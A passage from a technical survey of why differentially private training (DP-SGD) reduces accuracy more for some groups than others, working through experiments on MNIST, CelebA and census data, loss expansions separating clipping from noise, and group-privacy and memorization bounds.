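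The accuracy loss on the 8s depends heavily on the other settings. Esipova and colleagues repeated the private MNIST run with the same C, z, batch size and number of epochs, but with a smaller network and a learning rate of 0.01 instead of 0.05. Accuracy on the 8s was 26.3 per cent, compared with 77 per cent in the original run. Their non-private network reached only 84.3 per cent, so private training lowered accuracy by 58 points instead of 20.

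The direction of the effect is much more stable than its size. At ε = 5, Demelius and colleagues tested a wide range of settings on MNIST with about 90 per cent of the 8s removed. DP-SGD gave lower accuracy and a larger gap than ordinary training in every setting except those where ordinary training already did poorly. The gap remained even with the settings that made the private network most accurate.

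### Fewer and fewer men in a smile detector

Farrand and colleagues trained smile detectors on portraits from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Half of the portraits showed a smile. The detectors predicted smiling, not gender, so the shrinking group, men, was not itself a class. For each of five mixes of women and men, the researchers fine-tuned a pre-trained ResNet18 without privacy and at ε = 16.2, 4.98 and 1.15, with noise multipliers of 0.5, 0.7 and 1.5 respectively.

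The limit n/z alone cannot explain the accuracy gap between women and men, which appeared only when 30 men were left. As the share of men fell from 30 to 1 per cent, the average number of men in a batch of 32 fell from about ten per batch to one in every three batches. This reduced n/z thirtyfold, with little visible effect.

The contrast with MNIST probably arises because men and women smile in much the same way. The network can learn most of what it needs for men from the gradients of women's portraits, but it can't learn to answer "8" from the gradients of 2s and 5s. The limit applies to what the network can learn only from a group's own examples. This doesn't explain why 300 men were enough and 30 were not, but if the test portraits had the same mix as the training portraits, there were very few men to measure accuracy on when the training set had only 30.

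The strictest privacy level, ε = 1.15, did not produce the largest gap. In every mix except the most extreme, its gap was the closest to that of the non-private model. With 30 per cent men and several clipping bounds, it also had the smallest gap of the private models, 4.24 points. Farrand and colleagues attribute this to a loss of accuracy so great that the model is almost random. With 10 per cent men, overall accuracy was 91.65 per cent without privacy, 87.51 at ε = 16.2, 85.61 at ε = 4.98 and 71.05 at ε = 1.15. The gap did narrow because the model became less accurate for everyone, but "almost random" overstates the loss. A coin toss would score 50 per cent, and the strictest model kept about half of the non-private model's advantage over that.

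The paper's abstract and introduction claim more than these results support. The abstract says that even small imbalances can cause disparate impact, and the introduction cites the runs with 30 per cent men, where private training added 5.1 points of disparity at ε = 16.2 and 5.2 at ε = 4.98. But 30 per cent was the mildest imbalance tested, and no run had equal numbers of men and women. If a shortage of men had caused those 5 points, the gap should have grown as their share fell to 10 and then 1 per cent. Something else about the men's portraits is a more likely cause. Perhaps their smiles were harder to classify, or perhaps fewer of the men were smiling, since the paper describes smiles as balanced across the whole dataset, not within each sex. The results do support the narrower claim that private training can widen a gap even with a loose privacy budget. Xu and colleagues similarly found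 that a well-represented group can lose more accuracy.

The introduction also gives disparities of 19 and 52 points for the mix with 0.1 per cent men. A 52-point gap means the model was right about men at most 48 per cent of the time, which is worse than a coin toss, so it would be unwise to rely on the exact number.

### The length and the direction of the update

Clipping may explain differences in accuracy loss that group size does not. It shortens the summed gradient and also changes its direction. Shorter steps only slow training, and a higher learning rate can make up for that, but steps in the wrong direction move the model toward a different solution.

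Esipova and colleagues tested the two errors separately on MNIST, without noise and with 8s making up about 1 per cent of the training images. To isolate the length error, they trained one network with steps in the original direction but with the clipped length. In the ten-gradient example, that step would be (6.1, 6.7). To isolate the direction error, they trained another network with steps in the clipped direction but with the original length, which would be (13.4, 1.5) in the example.

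| Error kept | Accuracy on 2 | Accuracy on 8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length only | 99.0% | 93.5% |
| Direction only | 96.8% | 84.1% |

The direction error was worse for both digits, by 2.2 points for the 2s and 9.4 points for the 8s. Esipova and colleagues conclude that this gradient misalignment is the main cause of disparate impact. They argue that clipping repeatedly turns the update against the same groups, so the errors accumulate, while noise averages zero and tends to cancel out over many steps.

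The test is good evidence that direction matters more than length, but the direction-only network took steps that DP-SGD never takes. Clipping normally shortens the update as well as turning it, and a long step in a bad direction may do more harm than a short one. In an appendix, Esipova and colleagues note that no definition completely separates the error in direction from the error in length.

The paper also gives no matching baseline. The length-only network beat the 84.3 per cent that the non-private network scored on 8s in the main experiment, so the settings must have differed, and one can only compare the two rows of the table with each other. The losses listed beside the accuracies are puzzling too. When the network gets an image wrong, it has given the correct digit a probability below one half, so the logarithmic loss on that image is at least 0.69. With 6.5 per cent of the 8s wrong,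 their average loss must be at least 0.045, but the paper gives 0.005. Presumably the losses come from the training images and the accuracies from the test images.

The larger problem for the claim about the main cause is that the test included no noise. In the 2019 runs, clipping alone, with both its errors, lowered accuracy on the 8s by only 4 points. Accuracy fell from 93 to 77 per cent when Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov added noise to the clipped gradients, and a test without noise cannot explain that fall.

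## Mathematical analysis of unequal losses in DP-SGD

Tran and colleagues derived a formula that includes clipping and noise together, unlike the test by Esipova and colleagues. It splits the change in a group's loss into a part due to each. Tran and colleagues began with a simpler private method without clipping, where it is easiest to see why the same noise raises one group's loss more than another's.

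### Noise added to a finished model

The simpler method, output perturbation, trains a model without privacy and then adds Gaussian noise once to the finished parameters θ*. It works when the loss is convex (bowl-shaped) and includes a penalty on large parameters, because together these limit how far one record can move θ*. It is impractical for deep networks.

Let ψ be the noise, with standard deviation s in every coordinate. If the noise is small, a second-order Taylor expansion gives the loss of group a as

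$$\mathcal L(\theta^*+\psi;D_a)\approx\mathcal L(\theta^*;D_a)+\langle g_a,\psi\rangle+\tfrac12\,\psi^{\top}H_a\psi .$$

Here g_a is the group's average gradient and H_a is its Hessian, the matrix of all second derivatives of its loss. The Hessian describes curvature, or how fast the slope changes as the parameters move. Averaging over the noise removes the middle term, because ψ is as likely to point one way as the other. It also removes the off-diagonal entries of the Hessian, because the coordinates of the noise are independent. This leaves

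$$R_a\approx\frac{s^2}{2}\operatorname{Tr}(H_a),$$

where the trace Tr(H_a) is the sum of the diagonal entries, the total curvature over all parameters. The same noise costs more for a group whose loss curves steeply around θ*.

In a linear model with squared error, the prediction is ⟨θ, x⟩ and the trace for one example is 2‖x‖². The group's excessive risk is therefore s² times the mean of ‖x‖², regardless of the group's labels or size. This equals the average variance of ⟨ψ, x⟩, the amount by which the noise shifts each prediction. With s = 0.1, the loss rises by 0.04 for a group whose inputs have a mean squared length of 4, and by 0.16 for a group with a mean squared length of 16.

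Tran and colleagues drop the factor of 2 from the trace, which is harmless because it affects every group alike. But they also wrongly conclude that two groups fare equally if their inputs have the same average length. If every input in one group has length 2, and half the inputs in the other have length 1 and half length 3, the average length is 2 in both. The mean squared lengths are 4 and 5, so the second group loses more.

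For a linear classifier that outputs a probability f_k for each class k, the trace for one example is

$$\Big(1-\sum_k f_k^2\Big)\lVert x\rVert^2 .$$

With two classes, the bracket is 0.5 when the model gives both classes equal probability and 0.095 when it gives one class a probability of 95 per cent. Curvature is therefore greatest near the decision boundary. The correct label does not appear in the formula, so curvature is also low when the model gives a high probability to the wrong class.

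In tests with private logistic regression, groups with larger traces tended to have larger excessive risk. Tran and colleagues averaged 100 runs at each value of ε, from 0.005 to 0.5, which is much stricter privacy than in most experiments on unequal accuracy. An approximation meant for small noise therefore generally predicted the order of the groups' risks even when the noise was large.

### One step of DP-SGD

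The same expansion, applied to a single update of DP-SGD, gives the group's expected loss after the step:

$$\begin{aligned}\mathbb E[\mathcal L(\theta_{t+1};D_a)]\approx{}&\underbrace{\mathcal L(\theta_t;D_a)-\eta\langle g_a,g\rangle+\tfrac{\eta^2}{2}\,\mathbb E[g_{\mathcal B}^{\top}H_a g_{\mathcal B}]}_{\text{non-private part}}\\&+\underbrace{\eta\langle g_a,g-\bar g\rangle+\tfrac{\eta^2}{2}\big(\mathbb E[\bar g_{\mathcal B}^{\top}H_a\bar g_{\mathcal B}]-\mathbb E[g_{\mathcal B}^{\top}H_a g_{\mathcal B}]\big)}_{\text{clipping part}}\\&+\underbrace{\frac{\eta^2z^2C^2}{2B^2}\operatorname{Tr}(H_a)}_{\text{noise part}}\end{aligned}$$

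The gradient g_a and the Hessian H_a are again those for group a, now evaluated at the current parameters θ_t. The vector g is the average gradient over the whole training set, and ḡ is the same average after clipping. The subscript 𝓑 marks averages over one random batch of size B. The learning rate η, the noise multiplier z and the clipping bound C are as before.

(The published theorem omits B² from the noise part, although the algorithm printed beside it divides the noise by the batch size. With the batches of 32 that Tran and colleagues used, this overstates the noise part 1,024 times. The error doesn't affect comparisons of noise between groups, but it does affect any comparison of noise with clipping.)

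The non-private part describes an ordinary step, which lowers a group's loss if the group's gradient roughly agrees with the average gradient. In the clipping part, g − ḡ is what clipping removes from the average gradient, and a group loses progress to the extent that its gradient points in the same direction as g − ḡ. In the ten-gradient example, clipping to C = 1 changes the average gradient from (0.9, 1) to (0.9, 0.1), so it removes (0, 0.9). The inner product of (0, 0.9) with the majority's gradient, (1, 0), is 0, and with the minority's gradient, (0, 10), it is 9.

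The clipping part is therefore large for groups with long gradients. In a linear classifier, the length of an example's gradient is the length of its input multiplied by the size of the prediction error. Tran and colleagues emphasize the inputs, but in their experiments the correlation between input length and gradient length weakened during training. On MNIST, the gradients of the rare 8s were about seven times as long as those of the common digits. The inputs for 8s are not seven times as long, so the prediction errors must account for most of that difference.

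The noise part depends on the trace, so it is large for groups with large inputs or many examples near the decision boundary.

The clipping bound C affects the relative size of the two parts. The table continues the ten-gradient example with η = 0.01 and z = 0.8, and omits the small η² terms of the clipping part.

| C | Majority's progress lost to clipping | Minority's progress lost to clipping | Noise part per unit of trace |
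| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.0081 of 0.009 | 0.099 of 0.1 | 0.0000000032 |
| 1 | 0 of 0.009 | 0.09 of 0.1 | 0.00000032 |
| 10 | 0 of 0.009 | 0 of 0.1 | 0.000032 |

If the learning rate η is fixed, a tenfold increase in C makes the noise part a hundred times as large. The condition matters because doubling η cancels the effect of halving C on the noise.

Tran and colleagues also proved a condition under which clipping must cost group a more than group b. It requires a convex, smooth loss. With p_a and p_b as the groups' shares of the data, the condition is

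$$\lVert g_a\rVert\Big(p_a-\frac{p_a^2}{2}\Big)\ge\frac52C+\lVert g_b\rVert\Big(1+p_b+\frac{p_b^2}{2}\Big).$$

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and it is almost useless for small groups. The 8s made up 0.9 per cent of the MNIST training images in the 2019 experiment. Even if the other digits had gradients of length zero, the 8s would have needed an average gradient length of about 275 to meet the condition. Their average was 170, yet they clearly lost more accuracy than the other digits. Esipova and colleagues found the same weakness on Adult, a set of US census records. Clipping harmed one group more than the other, but the lower bound behind the condition was negative at every step they measured, so it did not predict the difference.

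### Splitting the clipping part

The proof loses so much because it replaces every inner product with its worst possible value, which discards the angles between gradients. Esipova and colleagues kept the angles. Let r = ‖ḡ_𝓑‖ / ‖g_𝓑‖, the fraction of the batch gradient's length that remains after clipping. They first compare the original step with one that has the same direction but the clipped length, and then compare that shorter step with the actual clipped one:

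$$R_a^{\text{mag}}\approx\eta\big\langle g_a,\mathbb E[(1-r)g_{\mathcal B}]\big\rangle+\tfrac{\eta^2}{2}\,\mathbb E\big[(r^2-1)\,g_{\mathcal B}^{\top}H_ag_{\mathcal B}\big]$$

$$R_a^{\text{dir}}\approx\eta\big\langle g_a,\mathbb E[r g_{\mathcal B}-\bar g_{\mathcal B}]\big\rangle+\tfrac{\eta^2}{2}\,\mathbb E\big[\bar g_{\mathcal B}^{\top}H_a\bar g_{\mathcal B}-r^2g_{\mathcal B}^{\top}H_ag_{\mathcal B}\big]$$

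These two effects add up to the whole clipping part. In the ten-gradient example, r is 0.67. Per unit of learning rate, the shorter step adds 3.3 to the minority's loss and the change of direction adds another 5.7. The shorter step also adds 0.3 to the majority's loss, but the change of direction cancels this because the update now points closer to the majority's direction.

Direction error costs group a more than group b if

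$$\mathbb E\big[\lVert\bar g_{\mathcal B}\rVert(\cos\alpha_a-\cos\bar\alpha_a)\big]>\frac{\lVert g_b\rVert}{\lVert g_a\rVert}\,\mathbb E\big[\lVert\bar g_{\mathcal B}\rVert(\cos\alpha_b-\cos\bar\alpha_b)\big]+\frac{\mathbb E[\lVert\bar g_{\mathcal B}\rVert^2]}{\lVert g_a\rVert},$$

where α is the angle between a group's gradient and the batch gradient before clipping, and ᾱ is the angle after it. In the example, clipping widens the minority's angle from 42 to 84 degrees and narrows the majority's from 48 to 6. The left side is 0.57 and the right side 0.05, so the condition holds easily.

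The proof assumes a convex loss and a small enough learning rate. The network that Esipova and colleagues trained on Adult had a non-convex loss, but the bound still stayed close to the true difference between men and women. This improves on the earlier condition. However, the new condition requires measuring the angles during training, so it can identify which group clipping is hurting but cannot predict this from the data.

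### Whether the noise cancels out

Esipova and colleagues argue that direction errors build up while noise cancels out. As evidence, they cite global scaling, a remedy that shrinks nearly all gradients by the same factor. Its noise term was much larger than DP-SGD's at each step, but it produced smaller gaps between groups at the end of training.

Theorists have also found that clipping and noise affect the overall convergence of private training differently. In the error bound of *Curvature-Aware Clipping* (2026), the learning rate multiplies the noise term but not the clipping term, so a smaller learning rate reduces only the noise term. The bounds in *Differentially Private Clipped-SGD* (2025) also include a clipping error that remains even without privacy noise.

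But this comparison holds the noise multiplier z fixed, which a fixed privacy budget doesn't allow. By the rough rule given earlier, z must grow in proportion to √T to keep ε the same over T steps. The noise part of one step is proportional to η²z², so its total over the whole run is proportional to T × η² × T, or (ηT)². Taking ten times as many steps, each a tenth as long, therefore leaves this total unchanged.

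Zero-mean noise also changes the loss on average. At a minimum of the loss, moving the parameters in either direction raises it, which is why the trace formula contains s².

One also cannot simply add up the formula's parts over a training run to get the excessive risk. Excessive risk compares the finished private model with the finished non-private one, while each expansion compares two possible next steps from the current point in private training. Esipova and colleagues acknowledge this.

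A simple calculation shows how much the sum can mislead. Take one direction in parameter space, and let h be the curvature of the whole population's loss in that direction and h_a that of the group's loss. Noise keeps pushing the parameters away from the minimum, and the gradient pulls them back with a force proportional to h. If v = z²C²/B² is the variance of the noise in one step, the two balance when the variance of the parameters reaches about ηv/(2h). The group's extra loss is then

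$$\frac{h_a}{2}\cdot\frac{\eta v}{2h}=\frac{\eta v}{4}\cdot\frac{h_a}{h}.$$

The per-step formula contains only h_a, but the accumulated loss depends on the ratio of h_a to h. If all groups rely on the same feature of the data, the ratio is close to 1 and the group's size hardly matters. If only group a's examples depend on the feature, then h = p_a h_a and the extra loss is ηv/(4p_a). For a group that makes up 1 per cent of the data, this is 100 times the extra loss when all groups share the feature. Clipping, which the calculation ignores, would further weaken the pull back towards the minimum.

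### Two-layer networks

In *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, Ruichen Xu and Kexin Chen analysed whole training runs without assuming convexity, but they had to assume very simple data. Each input consists of two patches, one containing a feature that reveals the class and the other containing random noise. Each of the two classes has a common feature and a rare one, and all four features are orthogonal. The network has a trained first layer with m neurons per class and a fixed second layer.

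They also assume large batches, a small learning rate, features larger than both the background noise and the privacy noise, and a loss that never falls below some constant on any test example. They call the last assumption mild because a noisy model is unlikely to be perfect.

For each combination of class and feature, the result depends on three quantities:

- The feature-to-noise ratio F = ‖u‖/σ_n, where ‖u‖ is the size of the feature and σ_n the standard deviation of the privacy noise in the averaged gradient.
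- The clipping factor Λ = C/(‖u‖ + σ_p√d), where σ_p is the standard deviation of the background noise and d the number of values in a patch.
- The share γ of the training data.

With high probability, the test loss after T steps is at most

$$e^{-\Omega(\Lambda\gamma\lVert u\rVert^2T/m)}\,\mathcal L_0+O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt n\,\gamma\Lambda}\right)+O\!\left(\frac{m}{\Lambda\gamma F}\right),$$

where 𝓛₀ is the loss before training, n the size of the dataset, and Ω and O hide constants. The first term disappears with training. The second is the error from learning on a finite sample, and the third is the cost of privacy. At a fixed privacy budget σ_n grows with √T, so longer training shrinks the first term and raises the third.

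Xu and Chen read three sources of disparity from this bound: differences in feature size, clipping and data imbalance. But these are not independent. In DP-SGD σ_n equals zC/B, and putting this into the last term gives

$$\frac{m}{\Lambda\gamma F}=m\cdot\frac{z}{\gamma B}\cdot\left(1+\frac{\sigma_p\sqrt d}{\lVert u\rVert}\right).$$

C cancels out. γB is the average number of the group's examples in a batch, so z/(γB) is the inverse of the n/z limit in the previous section. Two quite different arguments therefore give the same dependence on group size. Larger features reduce the accuracy lost to private training, although they also cause more clipping. In this model, heavier clipping harms a group with large features only through the finite-sample term.

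This seems to contradict Tran and colleagues, who found that large inputs raise a group's risk. The effect depends largely on which part of the input is large. Suppose a two-class linear model has one input x and predicts the correct class with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). When x rises from 2 to 8, x² grows sixteenfold, but the probability gets so close to 1 that the trace falls from 0.84 to 0.04. A large input that carries no information about the class would raise the trace without increasing that probability.

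The bound does not prove a disparity, because it is an upper limit on each group's loss, and a group with a higher limit may not have a higher loss. Xu and Chen also prove a lower limit on the expected loss. This limit rises as γ or F falls, but it includes a subtracted sampling error that can cancel the effect when the dataset is small.

Their experiments only partly test the analysis. On artificial data, more noise widened the gaps between groups, but the group with the largest features was also the largest group, so the effects of feature size and group size cannot be separated. On MNIST at ε = 3, they varied the number of 5s and kept 3,000 images of each of the other digits. Accuracy on the 5s was 97 per cent with 3,000 images, 93 per cent with 500 and 71 per cent with 100. They give no non-private accuracies, so some of that fall may be unrelated to privacy.

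Zhang and colleagues analysed a similar network in which the background patterns differ by class, so a network can classify an example by its class's main feature or by memorized background patterns. Privacy noise disturbs the background patterns more because they are spread over many directions, while the main feature lies in one. In their error bound, the noise term for atypical examples includes a factor of about √d that the term for ordinary examples lacks. On artificial data at ε = 8, private networks were almost as accurate as possible when the main features were strong. When the main features were weak, accuracy fell sharply, however distinctive the background patterns were. Non-private networks could still use those patterns. This gives a reason for unequal losses within a class, which the number of examples per class cannot explain.

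### From loss to accuracy

Most of these results concern the loss, while the 2019 finding concerns accuracy. Mangold, Perrot and colleagues (2022), in *Differential Privacy has Bounded Impact on Fairness in Classification*, object that a second-order expansion is loose for common classification losses, and that equal losses do not guarantee fair decisions. An experiment by Esipova and colleagues supports the second objection. When they added Tran and colleagues' loss penalties to DP-SGD on the Adult dataset, the gap in excessive risk between men and women fell from 0.17 to 0.05, but the gap in accuracy lost to privacy rose from 6.9 to 7.9 points.

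Mangold and colleagues analyze accuracy directly, using the confidence margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. The prediction for an example can change only if the private model's parameters are far enough from the non-private model's to overcome the example's margin. For a linear model, the margin of an example x changes by at most 2‖x‖ times the distance between the two sets of parameters. A group with many examples whose margins are small relative to ‖x‖ can therefore lose more accuracy, which agrees with the role Tran and colleagues give to the decision boundary.

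The effect of input size on squared error doesn't carry over so easily to accuracy. In a linear model without a constant term, doubling an input doubles both its margin and the disturbance from noise in the parameters, so noise flips the prediction just as often. Large inputs can still reduce accuracy through clipping, but the trace formula for squared error does not show that noise causes more mistakes on people with large inputs.

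Mangold and colleagues also prove that the effect of privacy on several fairness measures shrinks in proportion to √p/n, where p is the number of parameters and n the number of records. The proof requires a strongly convex loss, meaning the loss has at least some minimum curvature in every direction. A neural network's loss is not guaranteed to have this property. When predictions for a small group depend on features specific to that group, the loss may have very little curvature to limit how far noise moves the corresponding parameters.

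### Group size against gradient length

Theory and experiment agree best on the role of long gradients. On both MNIST and the census data, Xu and colleagues found that the group that lost more accuracy had longer gradients. The 8s in MNIST had long gradients because they were rare, but the men in the census data were not underrepresented, so their long gradients had a different cause.

The theories differ on the role of group size. In the two-layer analysis, a smaller share of the data always raises the bound on a group's loss. But Tran and colleagues call size a minor factor. They changed the relative sizes of groups in three datasets by subsampling and saw no noticeable effect on gradient lengths or excessive risk.

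Both can be right, because the data differ. Tran and colleagues compared groups such as men and women, or younger and older bank customers, who probably share most of the features that predict the answer. In the two-layer model, every group has a feature that no other group shares, as the rare 8s largely did on MNIST. The curvature calculation above likewise implies that a group's size matters only for the features it does not share. This distinction also fits the smile detector, which did about as well on men when they made up 1 per cent of the data as when they made up 30 per cent.

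It remains unclear why some well-represented groups have long gradients. One possible reason is that the model makes more errors on them, and on Adult the non-private model is less accurate for men. But in the Dutch census data used by Xu and colleagues, men had the longer gradients even though the non-private model was more accurate for them.

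## What the privacy guarantee itself implies for small groups

Clipping and Gaussian noise are only one way to achieve differential privacy. One referee of Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's paper thought that the guarantee alone would tend to reduce accuracy more for small groups. The output can depend only slightly on any single record, so a class with few records can have little influence in total. But the referee added that the effect was "not a foregone conclusion". If the definition does force a disparity on every private learner, no improvement in training methods can remove it.

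### Group privacy

Start with pure differential privacy, where δ = 0, and take two datasets D and D′ that differ in k records. One can get from D to D′ by changing one record at a time. Each change multiplies the probability of an outcome by at most e^ε, so after k changes

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{k\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S].$$

A group of k people therefore has a guarantee of kε. At ε = 0.1, ten people can change an output's probability by a factor of at most 2.7, while the limit for one person at ε = 8 is nearly 3,000.

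If δ is not zero, the same steps add a term of at most k·e^{kε}·δ, as Vadhan (2017) shows in *The Complexity of Differential Privacy*. Once k exceeds roughly ln(1/δ)/ε, this term is larger than 1 and the inequality no longer restricts anything. With δ = 10⁻⁵, that happens at about 115 people for ε = 0.1, 12 for ε = 1 and two for ε = 8.

The inequality also limits accuracy. Let S be the set of models that misclassify a certain member of the group, and let q be the probability of that error when the private algorithm trains without the group's k records. Under pure differential privacy, adding those records cannot reduce the probability below q·e^{−kε}. If the rest of the data gives no clue which of two answers is right, q is one half, and the lowest possible error rates are:

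| Records from the group | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 | ε = 3 | ε = 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 45% | 18% | 2.5% | 0.02% |
| 10 | 18% | 0.002% | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 100 | 0.002% | practically 0 | practically 0 | practically 0 |

A simple private method reaches these minimums. Within each group, it subtracts the number of no votes from the number of yes votes, adds noise from a Laplace distribution (a two-sided exponential) with scale 1/ε, and gives every member the answer that wins after the noise is added. If all k members have the same label, the noise reverses the vote with probability ½e^{−kε}, which is exactly the minimum. Each person votes in only one group, so holding separate votes in thousands of groups uses no more of the privacy budget than holding a vote in one.

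The definition of differential privacy therefore seriously limits accuracy on tiny groups when ε is small. It does not by itself make unavoidable the gaps that researchers have measured for groups of hundreds at ε between 3 and 10. In the 2019 digit experiment, the private network was trained with 500 images of the digit 8 at ε = 6.23 and misclassified 23 per cent of 8s, but group privacy puts no meaningful limit on accuracy at that group size and ε.

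Images are harder than votes because a network has to learn many things about a class at once. According to Vadhan, a private algorithm can estimate the averages of Q yes-or-no properties of n people with an error of about √(Q·ln(1/δ))/(εn), ignoring constants and a very slowly growing factor, and no private algorithm can do much better for arbitrary properties. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, 500 images and ε = 6, the error is about 3 per cent per pixel. An average image is not a classifier, but this shows that a private algorithm can learn a good deal about a group from 500 people.

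### Exact fairness under pure differential privacy

Some theorems seem to rule out fair private learning for groups of any size. Cummings, Kimpara and colleagues (2019), in *On the compatibility of privacy and fairness*, reported that differential privacy can preclude exactly equal error rates, even for a learner that knows the whole population. In the version that later authors discuss, no learner that satisfies pure differential privacy and equal opportunity can be more accurate than a constant classifier, which gives everyone the same answer. Agarwal, in *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Privacy in Machine Learning*, found a mistake in the proof and gave a different one:

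1. Single-record changes connect any two datasets. Each change can shrink the probability of a classifier but never to zero, so a classifier that the learner might produce from one dataset is possible on every other.
2. If the learner guarantees a fair result on every dataset, each classifier it might produce must then be fair on every dataset.
3. Any classifier that is not constant says no to some person in one group and yes to some person in the other. Imagine a population in which nearly everyone resembles one of these two people, and in which most of the first kind should get a yes and most of the second kind a no. The classifier is grossly unfair to the first group.
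4. Only constant classifiers remain.

The proof works for any finite ε and for both exact and approximate versions of the usual fairness measures. But it doesn't depend on the value of ε or the size of the groups, so it can't explain why small groups would lose more accuracy. The impossibility comes from requiring fairness with certainty on every possible population, so that even one unfair result in a trillion runs counts as failure. DP-SGD also fails this test, since its Gaussian noise gives every possible parameter setting some chance of occurring.

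Agarwal acknowledges that real populations are probably better behaved and that fairness with high probability might be enough. The conflict largely disappears under that weaker requirement. Cummings and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that is private and, with high probability, approximately fair. Jagielski, Kearns and colleagues (2018), in *Differentially Private Fair Learning*, designed two algorithms for equalized odds, using (ε, δ)-differential privacy instead of pure differential privacy. *Fairness Meets Privacy* (2025) proved an upper bound on the unfairness of a private classifier designed for demographic parity. The constants in that bound depend on the share of the smallest group.

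Even without privacy, requiring exact equal opportunity can make it impossible to do better than a constant prediction. In *On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints*, Pinzón, Palamidessi and colleagues (2021) constructed data in which people with identical features can have different correct answers. In one example, the best unrestricted classifier is right 68.75 per cent of the time, but no classifier with equal opportunity exceeds the 65 per cent achieved by always answering yes.

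### Rare subpopulations and memorization

A large group can consist of thousands of tiny subpopulations, and the limits on tiny groups then apply to each of them. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) studies data of this kind. Photographs of birds, for instance, vary by species, angle and lighting, and a few combinations are common while many others are rare. In a training set of n examples, many subpopulations appear exactly once. Some of these have a frequency of around 1/n and are likely to matter in later use, while others are so rare that they will practically never come up again. A learner that has seen only one example of a subpopulation cannot tell which kind it is, so it has to memorize all such examples to benefit from the useful ones.

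Feldman measures memorization as the probability that a model gives an example's label after training with that example, minus the same probability after training without it. Each single example that the model gets wrong adds at least

$$\tau_1=\frac{\mathbb E[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}{\mathbb E[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}$$

to the expected error, compared with the best possible learner. Here α is the frequency of a subpopulation, so τ₁ is the expected frequency of one that has appeared once. Feldman works this out for 50,000 examples from 50,000 subpopulations whose frequencies fall in proportion to 1, ½, ⅓ and so on. About 17 per cent of the examples are then the only one of their kind, and a learner that does not fit them has an error rate about 7 points higher than necessary.

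Differential privacy directly limits memorization. If an example's label has probability r given everything else in the data, a private model trained with that example included can predict the label correctly with probability at most e^ε·r + δ. With ten equally likely labels and negligible δ, this limit is 27 per cent at ε = 1. Above ε = 2.3 it exceeds 100 per cent and has no effect.

The cost can differ between groups. Feldman calculated it for ten classes at ε ≈ 1.8:

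| Subpopulations in the group | Training examples | Lowest possible error | Added error from limited memorization |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5,000 | 50,000 | 1.8% | 1.5 points |
| 5,000 | 10,000 | 11.3% | 3.5 points |
| 25,000 | 50,000 | 10.7% | 3.1 points |

The group with 10,000 examples loses more than twice as much accuracy as the first group. The third group also loses twice as much, although it is as large as the first. Both groups average two examples per subpopulation, while the first averages ten. A well-represented group can therefore lose more accuracy than a small one if its members are more varied. This might explain some of the census results in which men lost more accuracy than women, though nobody appears to have tested it.

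The calculation assumes that the label of one subpopulation gives no information about the label of another. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) describes later information-theoretic work that also finds it necessary to memorize single examples. The survey says it is unclear how far such results extend to more typical datasets.

Sanyal, Hu and Yang (2022), in *How unfair is private learning?*, used the long-tail model to build a theory of unfairness. Their population has a few large subpopulations and many small ones, which together form the minority. They prove that, when δ is small, a private learner that has seen fewer than about (ln 2)/ε examples of a subpopulation misclassifies it with probability greater than (1 − r)/3, where r is now the probability of the most likely label. For two equally likely labels, that probability is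 more than one in six. The threshold is about seven examples at ε = 0.1 but less than one at ε = 1, so at the privacy budgets common in experiments the result covers only subpopulations that are missing from the training data.

Their most striking theorem is flawed because it applies to private learners that cannot exist if the labels are unpredictable. It covers learners that never make a mistake on a subpopulation seen more than once, and states that, for ε below 1.11 and δ below 0.01, there are distributions on which such a learner's overall error is tiny but its error on the minority is at least 50 percentage points higher. By group privacy, a learner with zero error on a subpopulation after two examples has an error of at most (1 + e^ε)δ, or about 4 per cent, after none. But without examples it can only guess the labels, so its error cannot be that low.

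A weaker version of the idea still holds. Suppose 95 per cent of people belong to large subpopulations and the rest to subpopulations with five training examples each. At ε = 0.1, the noisy vote described above would be wrong about 30 per cent of the time for the minority and 1.5 per cent overall. Sanyal and colleagues also prove that the gap shrinks once ε is so small that the large subpopulations fall below the threshold too.

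They found both patterns in experiments. On CIFAR-10, the gap between overall and minority accuracy was small when privacy was very strict and the network highly inaccurate. Among networks with an overall accuracy of at least 75 per cent, the gap grew as ε fell. A private random forest trained on 21,000 law-school records gave similar results, which is evidence that the effect is not confined to DP-SGD.

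On CelebA, they trained networks to predict gender and used 11 other attributes, such as hair colour, to divide the portraits into subpopulations. Private training greatly reduced accuracy on the rare combinations. They then chose 11 different attributes that gave almost the same distribution of subpopulation sizes, and the large accuracy gap did not appear. Their theory cannot explain why the two results differ, because it treats all subpopulations as unrelated. A plausible reason is that the second set of attributes has less to do with how the network recognizes gender, in which case the rare combinations would share most of the useful features with the common ones.

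### A bound that shrinks with more data

Mangold and colleagues reach a more optimistic conclusion with the bound mentioned earlier, which shrinks as the dataset grows. For output perturbation, their results limit the change in group k's accuracy to

$$\big|\mathrm{acc}(\tilde\theta;D_k)-\mathrm{acc}(\theta^*;D_k)\big|\le\chi_k\,\frac{\Lambda\sqrt{32\,p\,\ln(1.25/\delta)\,\ln(2/\zeta)}}{\mu\,n\,\varepsilon}$$

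with probability at least 1 − ζ. As before, p counts the parameters and n all the records. Λ is the largest possible gradient length and μ the minimum curvature of the loss. In a linear model, χ_k is the group's average of 2‖x‖ divided by the size of the confidence margin. (The published theorem has an extra factor L that its proof does not produce.) DP-SGD has a bound of the same form, up to logarithmic factors and a worse dependence on ζ.

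The bound does not include the group's size, so a group of 100 people has the same bound as a group of 100,000 with the same χ_k.

For logistic regression at ε = 1, Mangold and colleagues calculated an upper bound on how much privacy could change accuracy parity between the sexes. The bound was 9.75 points on CelebA, with about 182,000 training records, and 0.26 points on folktables, a census dataset with about 1.5 million. Folktables also has fewer features, which lowers the bound. At ε = 1, the bound was informative only with at least 100,000 records. The differences they measured in 100 private models were smaller than the bound but followed the same trend. A private model can still be unfair, since it may inherit any unfairness of the non-private one.

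### When each result applies

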